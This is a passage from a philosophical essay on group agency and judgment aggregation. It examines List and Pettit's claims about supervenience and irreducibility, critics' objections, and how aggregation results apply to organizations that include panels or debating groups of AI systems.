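They can also differ because they assign roles differently. Suppose the first group leaves each premise to one specialist and accepts whatever follows from the specialists' answers. If member 2 decides P and member 3 decides Q, the group accepts both premises and their conjunction. If the two exchange roles without changing their minds, member 3 rejects P and member 2 rejects Q, so the group rejects all three propositions.

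Large organizations often divide work this way, and many of their members have no opinion on the matters that others decide. List gives the example of a state whose intelligence services lead it to act on beliefs about matters most citizens have never considered. Since most citizens have no attitudes to those propositions, the citizens' attitudes to them cannot determine the state's.

A group's attitudes can also depend on commitments made by people who are no longer members. Imagine two boards whose current members judge P, Q and P ∧ Q exactly as the second group does. Both boards would treat a past resolution as binding, but only the first has any, because its previous members resolved that P and that Q. The first board is therefore committed to P ∧ Q and the second rejects it, although their current members hold the same views.

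In each of these cases the group's view still depends on facts about people, but their current judgments are only some of those facts. List allows for others in his account of *holistic supervenience*, on which a group agent's attitude to a proposition supervenes on its members' attitudes across a web of connected propositions, on "other non-attitudinal contributions by the individuals", or on both. He does not specify these contributions. Carrying out a role would presumably be one, but the two boards fit his view only if the contributions also include what former members did. A broader base makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, since one can answer almost any counterexample by adding something else that people have done.

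Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, raises a dilemma for List and Pettit. Either a group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, or, under the condition in which they are, the function does not produce attitudes that the group holds as an agent. The two boards illustrate the first possibility if the function's only inputs are members' current attitudes. A function that also used past resolutions would give the right answer for each board, but it would not be an aggregation rule as the theorems define it.

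Ross (2006), in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, doubts that setwise supervenience is necessary. He thinks systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious. Justice Kennedy's deference to the majority's finding of coercion in *Fulminante* seems to be an example of such feedback.

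Ross has identified a gap in the argument. The theorems show that, under their assumptions, a rational group's judgments do not supervene propositionwise on its members' judgments. Setwise supervenience follows only if the members' judgments somehow determine the group's. List and Pettit infer this determination from their general view that a group agent's capacities must come from its members. This view is plausible, but it is a premise that no theorem proves.

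### Three kinds of collective attitude

People speak of what the electorate prefers, what everybody in an office knows and what a company intends. List argues that such phrases refer to three different kinds of attitude, which relate to individuals in different ways:

| Kind | What it depends on | Is it consistent? | Must the group be an agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate | members' attitudes to the same proposition | not necessarily | no |
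| Common | those attitudes and members' beliefs about one another's attitudes | yes, if each member is | no |
| Corporate | members' attitudes to connected propositions and their other contributions | it has to be, apart from local lapses | yes |

An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of individual attitudes, such as the majority opinion in a poll. It depends on the method of summary as well as on the individuals' attitudes. The political scientist William Riker likewise denied that there is a "will of the people" independent of the voting procedure. The individuals need not know one another or do anything together, so an observer can ascribe an aggregate attitude to the group of people born in a certain year. If majorities of a poll sample accept P and accept Q but a majority rejects P ∧ Q, the inconsistency is not a fault, because the sample is not an agent and does not have to act on its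 opinions.

Markets also produce aggregate attitudes. In the Iowa presidential election market, a Democratic bet paid one dollar if the Democrat won and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral trader who gave the Democrat a 60 per cent chance would pay up to 60 cents for it, so List reads the price as the market's degree of belief. Such beliefs tend to be coherent, but only as a by-product of traders seeking profit. If a bet on P costs 60 cents and a bet on ¬P costs 30, anybody can buy both for 90 cents and collect a guaranteed dollar, and traders will do so until the opportunity disappears.

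The same trading complicates List's claim that a group's attitude to a proposition depends only on its members' attitudes to that proposition. A bet on P ∧ Q can never pay more than a bet on P. If demand for the combined bet raised its price above that of the bet on P, traders would sell the combined bet and buy the bet on P. The price of the bet on P would then rise even though nobody had changed their mind about P. List lets the group's attitudes depend on people's betting dispositions as well as their beliefs, so his claim still holds if a willingness to buy the bet on P whenever the combined bet costs more counts as a disposition concerning P.

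A *common attitude* is one that every member holds, that every member believes the others hold, that every member believes the others believe the others hold, and so on. Such attitudes help people coordinate. In a standard example, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger who may be captured. If the first general sends a plan, he cannot know that it arrived until he receives a confirmation, and the second general cannot know that her confirmation arrived. The generals never reach a common belief that they will attack, however often the messenger gets through.

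List says that common attitudes satisfy *enriched propositionwise supervenience*, because a group's common attitude to a proposition P depends on its members' attitudes to P and on their beliefs about one another's attitudes to P. Two groups whose members have the same attitudes to P can therefore differ in whether they have a common belief in P. For example, a survey suggested that most white American adults in 1968 greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Learning the truth would have changed their beliefs about one another's opinions without changing anyone's own opinion of segregation.

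If each member's attitudes are consistent, the attitudes they all share must be consistent too, but the members may share very few. The judges in the contract case agree only on the legal rule, so a court that relied on shared judgments could not decide whether the defendant was liable.

A *corporate attitude* is one that a group holds as an agent. List defines beliefs and desires by their function. An agent's beliefs are the states that represent its environment and, together with its desires, guide its actions. In an organization, these states are arrangements of people and processes, and the definition does not require any member to share the organization's belief.

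The definition requires the group to be fairly rational. We usually still regard a person who behaves irrationally as an agent, because we have independent reasons to think that people are agents. The main reason to regard a group as an agent, however, is that its behaviour is coherent. A stampeding crowd is therefore not an irrational group agent, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it has beliefs and goals. A group may have isolated lapses, as people do, but if its behaviour were generally incoherent, there would be no group attitudes to ascribe to it.

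List and Pettit's claim about supervenience therefore concerns corporate attitudes. The impossibility theorems assume collective rationality, and only corporate attitudes have to meet this requirement for the group's own sake. Aggregate attitudes can follow the votes on each proposition separately because it does not matter if they conflict with one another.

The contrast is partly a matter of definition. List recognizes that some aggregation rules, such as the premise-based procedure, violate propositionwise supervenience, but he suggests that their results are better seen as potential corporate attitudes than as summaries of opinion. On his account, the judges in the contract case, taken in aggregate, reject liability by two to one, while the court, under the premise-based procedure, holds the defendant liable. The court's judgment determines whether the defendant has to pay.

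## Whether group attitudes are reducible to individual attitudes

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit built a theory of what groups are, called *non-redundant realism*, on their claims about supervenience. It holds that some organized groups really have beliefs and goals (realism), and that we cannot readily replace statements about those beliefs and goals with statements about the members' own (non-redundancy). One could accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, if a couple only ever does what both of them want, they may form an agent, but we lose nothing by describing what each of them wants instead.

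List and Pettit place their view between two others. *Emergentists* think that a group's mind involves something beyond what its members contribute, such as the "living force" that J. N. Figgis wrote of in 1913. *Eliminativists* think that there are no group agents and that talk of them is at best a figure of speech. Spiegel (2026) argues for an eliminativist view in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. For her, "Russia is the aggressor" is shorthand for many individuals who coordinate in waging a war.

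The case for realism rests on the functional definition of beliefs and desires. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen traces it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by asking what a player who wanted to win would do than by studying its circuits. List and Pettit think we are often in the same position with companies and governments.

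### The argument for non-redundancy

One can set out the rest of their case in steps:

1. A group agent's judgments must be consistent, and must settle the questions on its agenda, whatever consistent judgments its members hold.
2. On richly connected agendas, no procedure achieves this if it has no dictator, respects unanimity and decides each proposition by the members' judgments on that proposition alone.
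3. Some groups that face such agendas are agents, although they have no dictator and respect unanimity.
4. So, in those groups, the judgment on some propositions does not depend only on the members' judgments on the same propositions.
5. If so, we cannot readily replace statements about the group's attitudes with statements about its members' attitudes.
6. Statements about the group's attitudes help us to explain and predict what it does.
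7. So group agents are real, and talk of them is not redundant.

Step 2 is the canonical theorem, and step 4 follows from the first three. Groups that use the premise-based procedure sometimes overrule a unanimous judgment, as the workers did over their pay, so step 3 does not cover all of them. But for those groups, one can reach step 4 directly by comparing two profiles, as the last section did with two three-member groups. The other steps are philosophical claims, and critics have attacked several of them.

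### Whether a group must be rational on every profile

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus objected to step 1 in 2012. He contrasted List and Pettit's view of rationality, on which a procedure should be designed to be coherent on any input, with an "ecological" view drawn from Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer, on which a procedure is rational if it works well in the conditions in which people actually use it. A club of like-minded people might follow the majority on every question for decades without contradicting itself. It would be odd to deny that the club is rational just because its procedure would fail on combinations of judgments that never occur. As long as the procedure works, the club's judgment on each question follows its members' judgments on that question.

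List and Pettit replied that the degree of robustness a group's rationality needs can vary with its circumstances, and that independence still excludes most natural procedures. The first point concedes a good deal, because the canonical theorem assumes universal domain. Without that condition, one has to show for each kind of group that its members might disagree in a way that makes the group's attitudes irrational.

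The second half is true of the premise-based, sequential and distance-based procedures only if the profiles on which majority voting fails remain possible. When three judges decide on P, Q and P ∧ Q, majority voting fails on six of the 64 profiles. If we rule out those six, the premise-based procedure gives the same results as majority voting on the other 58, and so satisfies independence too. The Supreme Court could not rule them out, as *Fulminante* and *Tidewater* show, but Gaus's club perhaps can.

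Even the club's case is less clear than it looks, because supervenience concerns what would happen as well as what does. Suppose the club has a rule that its treasurer's view decides whenever majorities conflict, though they never have. If they could conflict, the club's judgments do not supervene propositionwise on its members' judgments, even though its minutes show no conflict. A second club with the same minutes but no such rule would contradict itself if its majorities conflicted. Gaus's objection therefore limits the argument to groups whose members could realistically produce a contradiction and that have some way of dealing with one, but these still include most courts and governments.

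### How we know what a group intends

A different objection grants that we correctly ascribe intentions to groups, but denies that these intentions are always rational. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, calls an intention *rule-determined* if the members' attitudes fix it according to a rule, such as majority voting. Reductionism, as he defines it, is the view that all group intentions are rule-determined. He reads List and Pettit as arguing like this:

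- Not all the group intentions that we identify are both rational and rule-determined.
- All of them are rational.
- So not all of them are rule-determined.

Flanagan says that this reasoning rests on an unstated assumption that we can identify a group intention that no rule determines. He thinks we cannot. We learn what a person intends mainly by listening to her. She has special access to her own mind, so we don't need to know anything about her neurons. A prime minister's spokesman can pass on what the prime minister intends because the prime minister has told him. But a company cannot tell its spokesperson what it intends. The spokesperson can only report what somebody has worked out from the members' attitudes, which requires knowing the rule that connects those attitudes to the company's. If every group intention that we can identify is rule-determined, and some are not both rational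 and rule-determined, then some are not rational.

Flanagan's example is *Tidewater*. We say that the Supreme Court decided to uphold the law, although a majority of the justices rejected each of the two grounds for upholding it. Justice Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions need not fit its beliefs about what justifies them. He still expects them to meet a lower standard, because we hesitate to ascribe any intention to a group whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

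The weak point in Flanagan's argument is the claim that not all group intentions are both rational and rule-determined. Flanagan summarizes the theorems as showing that no rule except dictatorship always produces consistent group attitudes, but that is true only of rules that satisfy independence and the other conditions. The premise-based procedure is also a rule, and it keeps a court consistent when the premises are independent of each other. Flanagan knows this but calls its results "merely consistent". He thinks that a rational agent has to reflect on a contradiction and choose which attitude to revise, whereas this procedure settles the matter in advance. A straw vote held under a fixed rule would satisfy him, but courts do not hold straw votes. No theorem shows that rationality requires this kind of reflection. Without that further assumption, a group's intentions can be both rational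 and rule-determined, and the argument lacks a premise it needs.

List and Pettit encouraged the misunderstanding with their own wording. In one passage they write that a group's attitudes on some matters are "not a systematic function" of its members' attitudes, and Flanagan reads this literally. Elsewhere they deny only that the group's attitudes are a majoritarian "or other equally simple function" of the members' attitudes, and their argument supports only this weaker claim.

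We probably don't need to know the rule to identify the intention either. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a court has ordered a defendant to pay knows what the court decided. She has to trust that the order comes from the court, but she doesn't need to know whether the judges voted on the premises or on the conclusion. If the board buys a site and advertises for a manager, a rival bank may guess that it intends to open a branch. Flanagan thinks that behaviour without testimony is too coarse to reveal something as specific as a decision to ban a drug. He may be right, but such behaviour is still some evidence of what a group intends, and a published ban states the decision explicitly.

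In *Tidewater*, the Court voted only on the conclusion. It held that the law was valid and formed no view of its own on the grounds. The majorities against each ground were aggregate attitudes in List's sense, and these can conflict with a court's ruling without the court contradicting itself. The Court did lack a reason for its decision. Flanagan is right that this is a serious shortcoming in an agent and that we still ascribe decisions to courts. But his example shows only that the Court's set of judgments was incomplete, which is not enough to support his argument.

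### Three senses of "irreducible"

Calling group attitudes irreducible can mean that facts about individuals do not determine them, that they cannot be defined in terms of individuals, or that individual attitudes are not the best explanation of what groups do. If facts about individuals did not determine a group's attitudes, no definition in individual terms could be correct. But facts about individuals could determine a group's attitudes even if nobody could state such a definition.

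Only emergentists hold that group attitudes are irreducible in the first sense. List and Pettit reject this view as firmly as Spiegel and Flanagan do. The serious disagreement is over definition and explanation.

*The normative standing of group agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit as believing that one cannot analyse a group's attitudes in terms of its members' attitudes. Their own wording, "not readily reducible", is more cautious. They also call their arguments for the autonomy of groups "epistemological", meaning that the arguments concern how difficult it is to derive a group's attitudes from its members'. Spiegel rightly emphasises this concession, because the theorems cannot support a stronger claim.

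An aggregation rule defines the group's judgments in terms of individual judgments. Under the premise-based procedure, "the court of three accepts P ∧ Q" means the same as "at least two judges accept P and at least two judges accept Q", which mentions only the judges' attitudes. Any rule allows such a definition if the group and the agenda are finite, because one can list the profiles of individual judgments on which the group accepts the proposition. Here there are 16 such profiles out of 64. A seven-member committee with the same agenda has 4⁷ = 16,384 profiles, so the list would be long, but the short definition would still work with "four" in place of "two". The canonical theorem excludes only definitions that mention no proposition except the one the group is judging.

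Sylvan objects to step 5 on different grounds. According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, List and Pettit infer irreducibility from two facts: group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and a group's belief in a proposition must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan replies that "depend on" is ambiguous, and that the second fact is true only on a reading that has no bearing on whether group attitudes are reducible. The first fact does not establish irreducibility either, since a group's belief in P might consist in its members' having some attitude to P that is weaker than belief.

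In *Fulminante*, Justice Kennedy accepted the finding of coercion without believing it. Suppose that all the members of a court accept its findings in this way, whatever they privately think. One could then say that the court's belief in P consists in its members' acceptance of P. Their votes on other propositions may have caused them to accept P, but those votes are not part of the court's belief. In the contract case, the court would believe that the defendant is liable because all three judges accept this as settled, although two of them think it false. Sylvan notes that theories of this kind are common in work on joint belief and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

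His proposal does not conflict with the theorems. If all the judges accept the same propositions for the court's purposes, every profile of acceptances is unanimous, and deciding each proposition separately is harmless. The theorems concern rules that must also handle disagreement. They apply to the judges' private judgments and do not cover attitudes that the judges adopt only after voting.

A defender of List and Pettit could reply that accepting P "as the court's view" is an attitude about the court, so the definition uses the notion it is meant to explain. Sylvan's side can fairly answer that to accept P in this sense is to be ready to rely on P in certain tasks, such as writing the order and deciding later motions, and that one can describe those tasks without assuming that the court believes anything. The proposal has more trouble with large organizations. Most employees of a bank have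 never heard of its interest rate forecast, so they do not accept it even in the weak sense. One would have to say whose acceptance counts, and the answer would differ from bank to bank.

Definitions of group attitudes in individual terms become unwieldy once we compare organizations. A definition that suits one court fails for a court that votes on the conclusion, for a company that leaves each premise to a specialist, and for a board that treats old resolutions as binding. To say what all companies that expect a tax rise have in common, one would have to list every combination of procedures, roles and attitudes that could amount to this expectation, and nobody could complete such a list. Descriptions of roles also tend to refer to the group, since one cannot say what a treasurer is without mentioning the body whose money she looks after. So "not readily reducible" fairly describes group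 attitudes in general, although it is false of a small court with a known procedure, the case List and Pettit use to introduce the idea.

### Explaining what groups do

List and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann later defended irreducibility in the third sense in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They accept that political events result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, but argue that we still need group-level explanations when a social regularity is robust to changes in the underlying individual facts. They draw their examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

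Suppose, for example, that the defendant before the court of three pays because the court found her liable. A court that votes on the premises makes this finding under 16 profiles of the judges' views, and she would have paid under any of them. If one judge in a unanimous court had instead found no breach, she would still have had to pay. If the court had not found her liable, she would not have paid. If we think of a cause as whatever makes the difference to whether an effect happens, the cause of her payment was the court's finding rather than the exact combination of the judges' views, because most small changes to that combination would not have changed the result.

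We get a different answer if we ask why the court found her liable. Each of the three judges could have held any of three other consistent views, so there are nine ways for a single judge to have judged differently. When the court is unanimous in finding both a contract and a breach, none of these nine changes would reverse the verdict, but in the original contract case seven would. The explanation in the original case therefore has to mention particular judges, above all Judge 3, because any change in her views would have reversed the decision. A group's judgments can thus be the right thing to cite when we explain what follows from them, even if we have to cite individual members' judgments to explain how the group reached them.

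An individualist can reply that "at least two judges accepted each premise" is just as robust as "the court found her liable", since it holds on the same 16 profiles and is about individuals. This seems correct for one court with a known procedure, where the group-level explanation is only shorter. But it fails when the procedure varies too. A defendant found liable pays whether the court votes on premises, votes on the conclusion or consists of a single judge, and no count of votes captures what these cases have in common. As with definitions, the case for speaking of groups is strongest for generalizations that cover many different organizations.

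The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two forms of holism about explanation. One is that we cannot do without explanations that cite groups. The other is that such explanations can sometimes suffice without an account of how individuals bring the result about. The argument from robustness supports the first but gives less support to the second, because judging how robust a regularity is requires some idea of the ways individuals might produce it. For example, if the defendant pays only because she fears the bailiffs, the regularity will not hold if the bailiffs go on strike.

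Robustness also does not show that groups have minds. A traffic jam delays everybody behind it regardless of which drivers are in it, but it has no beliefs. To support step 6, the robust patterns have to be the kind we expect of an agent, which forms beliefs in response to evidence and acts on them to get what it wants.

Moen argues that groups often fail this test because of strategic voting. He accepts that a suitable procedure can make a group's judgments consistent. But an agent's beliefs should also respond to the facts, and strategic voting can prevent a group's judgments from doing so. This is how the tenure committee declared the lecturer's teaching bad, although five of its seven members thought it good. An observer who treated the committee as an agent weighing the evidence would have predicted the opposite finding. To explain the actual finding, she has to look at what the individual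 members wanted.

The committee's finding about the teaching may not even guide its next decision. Suppose that a second lecturer has an identical teaching record and better research, which satisfies all seven members. The two members who had doubts only about research now want to grant tenure, so they vote that the teaching is good, and that finding passes by five votes to two. The committee has then judged the same teaching bad in the first case and good in the second. The members' aims, rather than anything in the committee's official beliefs, completely explain the change. This is a problem for the reply that people also believe things because it suits them, and that the finding still helps to predict the committee's behaviour, since the committee will defend it on appeal.

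Moen concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal conditions. This conclusion is too strong for groups whose members care about the reasons they give or have to follow their own precedents, as judges do, but it is a good objection to step 6 for committees whose members use the premises only to get the verdict they want. So whether a group's stated beliefs explain anything depends on its members' motives, which we can't infer from a theorem about aggregation.

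List and Pettit support step 6 with an analogy between groups and brains. We explain people by their beliefs because we could never predict their actions from their neurons, and they argue that we should explain groups by the groups' beliefs for the same reason. They acknowledge that we describe groups and their members in the same terms, whereas we do not say that neurons believe or want things. They think this difference is unimportant, but it weakens the analogy a good deal, because we can ask the members of a group what they think. An observer who has read the judges' opinions and knows the procedure can work out the court's judgment, and nobody can do anything comparable with neurons. The analogy is better for a large company whose records are closed to outsiders.

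### Whether groups exist at all

Spiegel objects to realism about group attitudes. She says the convenience of positing them doesn't show that they exist. Thermodynamics, for example, is easier to use than statistical mechanics, which describes the behaviour of the particles in a gas, but it reduces entirely to statistical mechanics. She thinks it may be possible in principle for anthropologists, with the help of AI, to describe collective behaviour ever more fully in terms of individuals.

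The comparison does not support her conclusion, because statistical mechanics explained what temperature is without leading physicists to deny that gases have a temperature. If somebody reduced a company's beliefs to facts about its staff with equal success, the company would still have beliefs. List and Pettit would have to give up the claim that talk of group agents is not redundant, but they could keep their realism.

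Spiegel's argument about the theorems is stronger. She says that when people cannot combine their judgments consistently, one could conclude that they have failed to form a group, or relax the conditions, without adding a group mind. The theorems do allow either response. Step 3, which says that some groups are agents, is based on observing organizations, not on the mathematics. But her own alternative does not avoid group attitudes as clearly as she suggests. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans survived because they learned to hunt with a shared goal, while chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together each want the catch for themselves. Spiegel proposes to model such cooperation as a function from individual intentions to a shared norm. This is an aggregation rule, and whether to call its output the group's attitude is largely a question of terminology.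 Tomasello's theory may explain why seven people are willing to serve on a committee, but it does not predict their verdict on tenure.

List and Pettit also argue that we need group agents to assign responsibility. If we hold an organization responsible for what its leaders did in its name, its members have a reason to change how it works. Spiegel's counterexample is the fine of about five billion dollars that American regulators imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy collected data on some 87 million users without their consent. She argues that the cost of such a fine may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about it, and that it would be fairer to give named people duties and punish them for neglecting them. Her worry about corporate punishment is reasonable but largely empirical. A fine might improve a company or fail to, whether or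 not the company has beliefs of its own.

### Whether the members remain agents

Carol Rovane agrees with List and Pettit that group agents are real, but thinks they cannot consistently combine this view with their individualism. List and Pettit take human beings to be natural persons, who remain agents in their own right when they join a group. Rovane argues that nobody is an agent by nature. An agent exists wherever thoughts and decisions form a rational unity, and achieving this unity always takes effort and will. People can achieve it across a single human life, within part of a life, or across parts of several lives. In the last case, some of each member's thoughts belong to the group's point of view, and the member typically no longer has one rational point of view that covers her whole life.

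If Rovane is right, a group's members may not be unified agents with their own attitudes on the questions the group judges. In that case, the group's attitudes could not be reduced to theirs. The theorems' assumption that each member has a single consistent judgment set would also fail.

Kennedy's conduct in *Fulminante* counts against Rovane's claim about what is typical. He weighed his own opinion of the confession against the need for a clear mandate, and he did so from one point of view. An employee who resigns because she cannot accept her company's policy does the same. Both take part in a group agent while remaining agents themselves, a combination Rovane considers unstable.

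Other cases suit Rovane's view better. An official may spend the week enforcing a rule that she campaigns against at the weekend, without asking how the two fit together. List and Pettit would describe her as one person with two roles, and Rovane would describe her as a human being who contains parts of two agents. Both descriptions fit her behaviour as long as nothing forces her to choose between the two commitments. If her office asked her to report the other campaigners, she would have to decide what she thought, all things considered. Most people can do this when they have to, and that ability is enough for the kind of individualism that List and Pettit need.

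## Predicting what organizations with AI members will do

Organizations increasingly give research, programming and customer service to teams of AI systems, which may divide up the work, discuss it or vote on it. Developers mostly test these systems one at a time. But a group's decisions don't always closely follow its members' separate attitudes, even when all the members are people. A forecaster who tests each AI system in an organization, interviews each person and expects the organization to do what most of them favour may therefore be wrong.

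### When a mixed organization is an agent

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organizations and AI systems can both be agents, because beliefs and desires are defined by their function and do not require any particular material. He calls this material "hardware", which is biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in companies and courts. He describes group agents as a special case of AI systems and expects the boundaries between the kinds of hardware to blur.

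An insurer might decide claims with a panel of two human adjusters and three AI systems. The definition of a group agent applies to this case, though List does not discuss it. The insurer is a group agent if it keeps track of what the panel finds, has aims such as paying valid claims and refusing others, and acts on those findings. It can be a group agent even if the panel's members disagree about a claim or about the insurer's aims.

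By contrast, if a thousand shareholders each ask the same chatbot for advice and then sell, they may bring down the share price, but they are only a collection. No procedure combines their views into a common one, and nobody has to resolve contradictions among their reasons. Even when people cooperate, as when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, List says the agents are still the individuals. The same would be true of neighbours who each send an AI assistant to arrange a joint purchase.

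Whether the three AI systems on the panel are really members matters little for prediction, although List regards some weaker AI systems as tools rather than agents. If the insurer counts their votes, those votes help determine its decision just as the adjusters' votes do. Members make up the group, whereas designers only influence an AI system causally, so a forecaster needs to know how the systems actually vote, which may differ from what their designers intended. The theorems also apply to the panel, because they require only a consistent and complete set of yes-or-no answers from each member, which a program can supply as well as a person can.

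A forecaster who knows how each member would answer alone can still mispredict the panel's answer for three reasons. The procedure may make the panel's answer to one question depend on members' answers to other questions. Discussion may change members' answers before the panel combines them. Or the panel may divide the work so that no member judges the whole claim.

The theorems of judgment aggregation concern only the procedure for combining judgments, because they take members' judgments as given and assume that every member has judged everything on the agenda. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues more broadly that AI systems that each behave as intended can form problematic collectives. This may be true, but the theorems don't prove it. The evidence comes from experiments on discussion and divided work.

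### Combining the answers

Suppose that the insurer pays a claim only if the policy covers the loss and the loss is genuine, and that the panel divides like this:

| | Covered? | Genuine? | Pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjuster 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Adjuster 2 | yes | no | no |
| System 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| System 2 | no | yes | no |
| System 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

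A forecaster who asked each member whether to pay would predict a refusal. If the panel votes on the two conditions, it pays.

Numerical estimates can conflict in the same way, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out. Suppose three forecasting systems all calculate a shop's revenue as its number of customers times what each spends. One predicts 10 customers spending £30 each, another predicts 20 spending £20, and the third predicts 30 spending £10. The average and the median are both 20 customers and £20, which implies revenue of £400. But the systems' revenue estimates are £300, £400 and £300, with a median of £300 and an average of £333. An organization that pooled each figure separately would therefore publish a revenue estimate that did not equal its customer estimate times its spending estimate.

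According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most groups of language models decide by majority vote, by consensus or by leaving the decision to a judge. Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting", so a forecaster may not be able to tell from a published description which procedure a group uses. In one exception to these three procedures, the group adopts the answer of the agent with the lower "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If that agent ignored the others, it would be a dictator in the theorems' sense, and the group would be exactly as consistent as that agent.

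The review also concludes from the standard criteria for combining preferences that no optimal procedure exists for such groups. This conclusion is too strong. Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure for ranking three or more options meets all of his conditions, but a group that needs one correct answer to a mathematical problem can do without some of them.

No published experiment seems to have given several language models a connected agenda, recorded each model's judgments and counted how often the majority judgments contradicted one another. Legal scholars have documented such contradictions on the US Supreme Court for decades, as *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* notes. For AI systems, the claim that majority voting will sometimes produce contradictions rests on the mathematics alone, and we can't tell from the mathematics how often they will occur.

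In the nearest experiment, researchers trained single language models on texts by simulated authors. The models accepted sentences roughly in proportion to how often the authors asserted them, so their judgments were inconsistent even though every author was consistent. This is a discursive dilemma among the simulated authors, so it does not show what happens when several trained models vote. But it is a reason to check whether each model's own answers are consistent before running the missing experiment on voting, because inconsistent members can produce contradictory majorities even on agendas where consistent members never would.

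### How much copies of one model disagree

Majority judgments can conflict only if members disagree, and AI systems may disagree less than people do. Copies of one model have the same trained parameters, so they can differ only in their instructions, the information they receive and the randomness in their word choice. Models from different companies are also somewhat alike because their training text overlaps.

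Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports a measurement of this. The study ran groups of five language models on 12 topics from real citizen assemblies, in which members of the public discuss questions such as climate policy and health care. It used nine single-model configurations and two that mixed models from different companies. There were three conditions, one of which had no discussion, and five runs of each combination, which makes 1,980 runs. Each agent rated statements about the topic and ranked policies, as the human participants had done. Flechtner then measured the average distance between members' answers before discussion:

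| Group | Average distance between members |
| --- | --- |
| People | 18.8 |
| Models from different companies | about 9.5 |
| All groups of language models | about 6.5 |

Groups of language models began with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and mixing models from different companies raised this to about half. These figures probably understate how much copies of a model can differ in practice, because the study set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness in their answers. The figures also describe ratings and rankings, not yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions.

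*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concerns mistakes rather than opinions. As its title indicates, the errors of nine AI judges can be so correlated that the panel is worth only about two independent votes. By a standard formula for the reliability of an average, this happens if the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.44.

Agreement among copies of an AI model makes inconsistent majority judgments rarer. Suppose that seven members judge P, Q and P ∧ Q, and that each is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets. If all seven judge independently, the majority judgments are inconsistent 18 per cent of the time. If three are copies of one model that always agree, this falls to 8 per cent. With four copies it falls to zero, because the copies form a majority and their judgments are consistent. The model then determines the group's judgments even though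 the rule counts every vote equally, so a forecaster needs to know only the model's judgments.

This reasoning fails if the copies do not always agree. Suppose that a model accepts each premise on 60 per cent of its runs, independently, and always draws the right conclusion from the premises it accepts. Each run then resembles one of the independent members in List's calculations. If an organization takes the majority of several runs on each question, the chance of inconsistency rises from 12 per cent with three runs to 96 per cent with 101. If the model accepts each premise on 95 per cent of its runs, the chance is only about 1 per cent with three runs, and it shrinks as the runs increase. Whether more votes make contradictions more or less likely therefore depends on how firmly the model holds each premise.

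Copies can also disagree because they have different evidence. If one copy on the claims panel is given the policy and another is given photographs of the damage, they may disagree as much as two people would.

### Changes of mind

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, come close to isolating the effect of discussion. They gave moral dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds to try to reach a shared judgment. The agents rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 to 7.

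In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups rated the harm as more acceptable than single models did. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

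The procedure cannot easily explain this shift. The members of each group were copies of one model judging the same dilemma, so apart from random variation they started from the same view. Any rule that respects unanimity would have left that view unchanged, so the members themselves changed their views. However, the groups produced much more text than the single models, so some of the shift may come from longer reflection.

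It is also unclear why the groups' judgments shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups gave more weight to treating everyone's interests equally, but their separate estimates for each model show the opposite in five of the six models. Groups were also more willing to do direct harm in five of the six. Human groups shift towards the greater good too, but a forecaster can't infer from that how far a new model will shift.

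Discussion can also remove information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to each of 1,754 moral and news questions into short factual statements and marked those that could affect the answer. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and Wan and colleagues recorded which facts any agent still mentioned.

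Between 22 and 72 per cent of the important facts had disappeared by the last round, depending on the model, the type of question and who could communicate with whom. Some loss would have happened without communication, because models shorten what they repeat. But copies of GPT-4.1 that went through three rounds on the news questions without communicating dropped only 19 per cent of the important facts, compared with 68 per cent when every copy received messages from all the others. Mixing models from three companies slowed the loss but did not stop it.

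These percentages overstate how much information the groups lost when deciding, because an agent can use a fact without repeating it. Wan and colleagues therefore also looked at cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, and groups got 19 per cent of them wrong. This suggests that the lost information sometimes affects decisions. But choosing only cases that the single model got right favours it, because it might also have got some of them wrong on a second attempt.

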